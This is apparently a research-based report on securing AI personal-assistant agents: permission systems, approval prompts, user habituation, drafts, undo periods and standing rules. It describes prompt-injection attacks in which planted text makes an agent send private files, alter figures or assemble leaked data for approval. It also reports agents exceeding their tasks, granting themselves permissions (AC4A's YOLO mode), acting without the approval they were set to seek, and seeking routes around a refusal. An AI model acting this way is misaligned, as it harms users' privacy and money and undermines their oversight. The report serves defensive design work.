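A permission system can only enforce the rules somebody gives it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL assumes that the request is trustworthy and the policies are correct. It also notes that information may still leak when steps that are each permitted are combined.

Even under perfect rules, an agent can do harm with the actions it is allowed to take. An agent allowed to create events on 29 June can fill the day with them. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that uses local files and email to send meeting reminders with summaries attached. A hijacked version can use the same access to send out private files. Narrower permissions could restrict it to one folder and a few recipients, but it could still send the wrong file from that folder.

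Permissions also don't ensure that a message is accurate. If the user lets her assistant write to Ben about the lease, it may still offer him the wrong rent. In CaMeL, the reading model often supplies the wording of a summary, and a planted instruction can change what it writes. The summary then goes to the right person, correctly labeled, but contains a false figure. Similarly, a rule about recipients would not have stopped James Frakes's agent from sending his buyers "$1".

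The plan itself can also be wrong. If the planning model misinterprets "clear my Friday", it may write a program that cancels the user's existing meetings. A label check would not block this program, because the model has read nothing hostile and every value comes from a trusted source. AC4A would block the cancellations if the user had granted only read access, but not if she had granted write access for Friday, which she might well do if told that the agent needed it.

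### Is the lost usefulness acceptable?

Eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations propose designs that prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, which they consider a valuable trade-off (paper quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*).

The best argument for their position is that a user knows when a check blocks a task and can do the task herself in a few minutes, but if a thief gets her mail, she may not find out for months and can't get it back.

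How much usefulness is worth giving up depends on the numbers. Let *q* be the share of tasks in which somebody attempts an attack, *s* the reduction in the attack success rate, *C* the harm from a successful attack, *f* the share of tasks lost to the checks, and *V* the cost to the user of each lost task. The checks are worth having if

*q* × *s* × *C* > *f* × *V*

In Girrens and Wang's test, the label checks had an *f* of 24% and an *s* of 0.4%. Suppose that an attacker tries something in one task out of 100 and that a lost task costs the user two dollars. The checks are then worth having only if a successful attack would cost her more than $12,000. But if attackers switch to false addresses, and the checks reduce their success rate by 60 percentage points, the threshold falls to $80. (The attack frequency, the two dollars and the 60 points are hypothetical, though about 60% of the false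 memories that Torres and colleagues planted did change what the assistant did.)

An $80 threshold is very low for a mailbox that can reset the passwords to the user's other accounts. Strict label checks therefore make sense for payments and for mail to new addresses, where false values do the most damage, but much less sense for adding a dentist's appointment to a private calendar.

The opposing argument is that users will grant everything, so narrow permissions won't limit the agent in practice. If someone asks for a dinner reservation and learns which permission is missing, granting it is the quickest way to get the reservation. AC4A's permissions don't expire, so a year of such approvals could leave the agent with nearly as much access as an ordinary token would have given it on the first day. AC4A also has an experimental mode, called YOLO, in which a model works out the missing permissions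 and grants them itself, though Sharma and Grossman say this mode isn't secure.

Writing good rules in advance is no easier. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to specify the system's policies and keep them up to date. Willison says this makes him deeply nervous. He has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system for Amazon's cloud.

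To spare people this work, Abaev and colleagues propose software that learns the rules. It records which tools an agent uses during a trial period, in what order and with what kinds of input, then blocks or flags anything else. This suits an agent that does the same few jobs every day, provided nobody attacks it during the trial. A personal assistant gets new kinds of requests all the time, so the software would often block something the user wanted.

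The claim that users will grant everything is more convincing when they have to make many small decisions than when the designer has made the decision for them. For example, a calendar service could offer "add events" and "delete events" as separate scopes, and an assistant's provider could request only the first. The user would see no extra questions, and the assistant could not delete an appointment when asked to "find room for a meeting".

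## Does asking the user for approval help?

An approval step can catch mistakes that permissions allow. James Frakes's agent had permission to message his buyers, but he would surely have stopped a message offering land for a dollar if he had seen it first. Approval helps only if the software shows what the agent is about to do and the user reads it.

### What an approval step must do

Asking for approval helps only if the harness holds the mail or payment until the user confirms, even if she never answers. The Electric Elves assistants didn't meet this requirement because they acted on their own after five minutes without a reply.

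The request also has to show the action's effect in terms the user can judge, such as "send your tax return to an address you have never written to". She can learn almost nothing from a tool's name and a thread number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and attributed 105 of them partly to the user's review. In 31 reports the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action.

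Sometimes an action's effect depends on earlier steps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells her agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows a planted instruction to copy the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless the approval prompt shows what is in the file.

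Finally, the approval has to cover exactly one action, such as sending this text to this recipient with this attachment. If anything changes after the user approves, the software must ask again. Signed payment mandates do this for purchases. The same check on messages would catch a fault that replaced an approved text with "$1" before it was sent.

Designers shouldn't rely on approval steps alone, because attackers can get around them, and so can an agent that looks for another way after the user refuses.

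Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters. They recruited 80 volunteers, gave 20 people each version of the prompt, and asked everyone to judge 12 requests, half of them harmful:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
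| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, and they took twice as long as they did with the short description.

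### From the setting to the action

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 research systems that let permissions differ from one user to another, including AC4A. They classified each system by how it handles three stages:

- **Specification:** how the user states a rule. She might write a sentence, choose from a fixed list, or write program code. Some systems don't let her state one at all.
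- **Derivation:** how the software turns her choice into an internal rule. It can use her rule exactly, translate it by a fixed procedure, or have a model interpret it or guess what she would want.
- **Enforcement:** how the software detects a violation. It can rely on ordinary code, a second model or the user herself, or simply trust the agent to comply.

A rule can go wrong at any stage. Suppose the user writes "never mail my accountant without asking me", and a model turns this into a rule that lists the accountant's old address. Ordinary code will enforce that rule as written, so it won't stop the agent from mailing the accountant's current address without asking.

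Twelve of the systems are designed to reduce the user's work, eleven use mathematically precise rules, and twelve enforce rules without relying on a model's judgement. No system fully achieves all three, and nobody has formally proved that any system's enforcement code is correct. Only six clearly let the user change or revoke a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also recorded whom each system is meant to protect against. A system can appear in more than one row:

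| Assumed source of the danger | Systems |
|---|---|
| A well-meaning agent that makes mistakes or follows planted text | 10 |
| Tools from other companies | 6 |
| Outside data only | 2 |
| The agent's provider | 1 |
| None stated | 6 |

Without a stated threat model, it is hard to tell whether a system failed to stop an attack or was never meant to stop it. The provider is almost entirely missing, as it is from the written threat models.

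In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave them no permissions to set. With its "Needs approval" setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and its log marked the action as not requiring approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

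An unwanted draft does little harm because nobody else receives it. But a user who chooses "Needs approval" reasonably expects the agent to stop, and she could not have learned from the setting that drafts are exempt.

### How people get used to prompts

People were approving permission prompts out of habit long before language models. Hossain and colleagues cite research on ordinary software, including a 2010 field experiment in which Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate without weighing them. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens Android showed when they installed an app.

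Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are harmless. If 3% deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

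Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

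The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, which it was about to make the default. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% within a session is what you would expect if people stopped reading the prompts.

The automatic reviewer, a second model, blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted, the reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic wrote at the time that the reviewer was no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high. It is probably a better check than a tired user, but anyone who doesn't trust the agent's model has only limited reason to trust the reviewer.

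*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied tasks closer to those of a personal assistant. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of mail, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action still let through 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task.

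Some of those approvals were sensible. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to about 32%. In another group, a model selected which actions needed the user's approval. It referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them.

Alerts that interrupt people's work help somewhat more than fixed warnings. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. With a fixed warning on the screen, 8.6% noticed anything odd, compared with 25.0% when an alert interrupted their work. For the mail agent, the alert raised the figure only from 9.3% to 15%, probably because it takes effort to check whether an email is genuine. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent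 more after seeing the alerts, which they took as a sign of a well-protected product.

### How many harmful requests get through?

Let *r* be the share of requests that the user reads closely, and *d* the share of harmful requests that she recognises when she does. If she approves everything else, the share of harmful requests that pass is

1 − *r* × *d*

If a user reads 20% of approval requests closely and spots 80% of the harmful ones she reads, 84% of harmful requests pass (1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84). The 20% and 80% are hypothetical, but the result is close to the 86.4% that passed in Anthropic's experiment.

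Better prompts alone would not help this user much. Even if she recognised every harmful request she read, 80% of harmful requests would still pass because she doesn't read them. If she instead read every request and still spotted only 80% of the harmful ones, 20% would pass.

One way to raise *r* is to ask less often. Suppose the agent takes 50 actions a day, ten of them irreversible, and the user has the patience to read ten requests closely. Over a long period, the agent attempts 100 harmful actions, half of them irreversible:

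| | Asks about everything | Asks only about irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 50 | 10 |
| Share she reads closely | 20% | 100% |
| Irreversible harmful actions that pass | 42 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Reversible harmful actions that pass | 42 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| All harmful actions that pass | 84 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Eight more reversible mistakes get through, which she can repair if she notices them, but 32 fewer irreversible ones do. With these figures, asking less often reduces the total number of mistakes that get through as long as more than 20% of the harmful actions are irreversible.

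The calculation assumes that she spends the attention she saves on the remaining requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes a similar assumption in a simulation of a reviewer who gets tired after a certain number of requests. With a capacity of 50 requests, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the agent asked about every action, and 22% when it asked about 72% of actions. These results show what would happen if people tired this way, but Turan didn't measure real people.

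Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts, so having few prompts is not enough to make people read them. People seem to read more carefully when the question is worth their time. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though many of those plans are probably just not what the user wanted.

A provider could measure how carefully its users read approval requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether the user catches them, and watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. For example, an assistant could occasionally show a fake request to pay an unknown shop. If the user approved it, the assistant would cancel the payment and tell her the request was fake. Most people would find this irritating, but they would learn something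 about their own *r* and *d* before a real attempt at theft.

### Drafts, undo periods, rules and notices

An agent can draft an email and leave the user to review and send it. If she ignores the draft, nothing goes out. She can also fix a wrong figure without rejecting the whole message, which a choice between "approve" and "deny" doesn't allow. Amazon's Bedrock Agents similarly lets a person change the details of an action before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

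Having the agent draft emails for the user to approve works well because people are used to rereading an email before they send it. But a user who gets 30 drafts a day may start sending them unread, and a wrong recipient is easy to miss when the message is well written.

With an undo period, the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it in time. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions but didn't test one. A countdown saves the user a click when the agent is right, but it treats her silence as consent, as Electric Elves did. If she looks at her phone once every two hours, she has only about an 8% chance of seeing the action before a ten-minute countdown ends. For an agent that works at night, the countdown would have to last until morning. Sometimes the user can reverse the action afterwards, for example by restoring a deleted calendar entry if the calendar keeps a copy.

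One group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. This group saw fewer prompts than the people who approved every action (10.9 on average, compared with 18), but the share of actions beyond the agent's task that they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, the participants had approved 133.

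This result gives reason to doubt that fewer prompts always make people more careful. It doesn't show that fewer prompts make people less careful, because Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anybody. The rules were also very broad. A rule about all spending doesn't distinguish a taxi the user asked for from a lounge pass she didn't request. Narrower rules, such as "mail these five people without asking" or "never pay a new shop", would leave fewer cases to decide later.

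Notifying the user after the agent acts takes the least of her attention but can't prevent the action. Many agents effectively work this way already. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that they typically run a task from start to finish and the user inspects only the result. A notice helps if the user can still repair the damage and the notice comes from a source the agent can't alter, such as her bank.

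The methods suit the assistant's three jobs differently:

| Method | Mail | Calendar | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the act | New recipients and private attachments | Cancelling a meeting with other people | New payees, bank transfers and non-refundable bookings |
| Draft | Most replies | Invitations to other people | A filled cart that she pays for herself |
| Undo period | Helps only until the message leaves | Her own entries | Orders that the shop lets her cancel |
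| Standing rule | A list of people the agent may write to | Free to add entries, never to delete them | Spending caps and a list of shops |
| Notice after the act | Too late for a leak | Changes to her own entries | Small card payments that she could dispute |

For the dinner with two friends, the assistant could read the user's calendar without asking and write to the friends under a standing rule. It could add the dinner to her calendar and tell her afterwards. She would then only need to read closely the draft message to a restaurant she has never written to and the request to pay its deposit.
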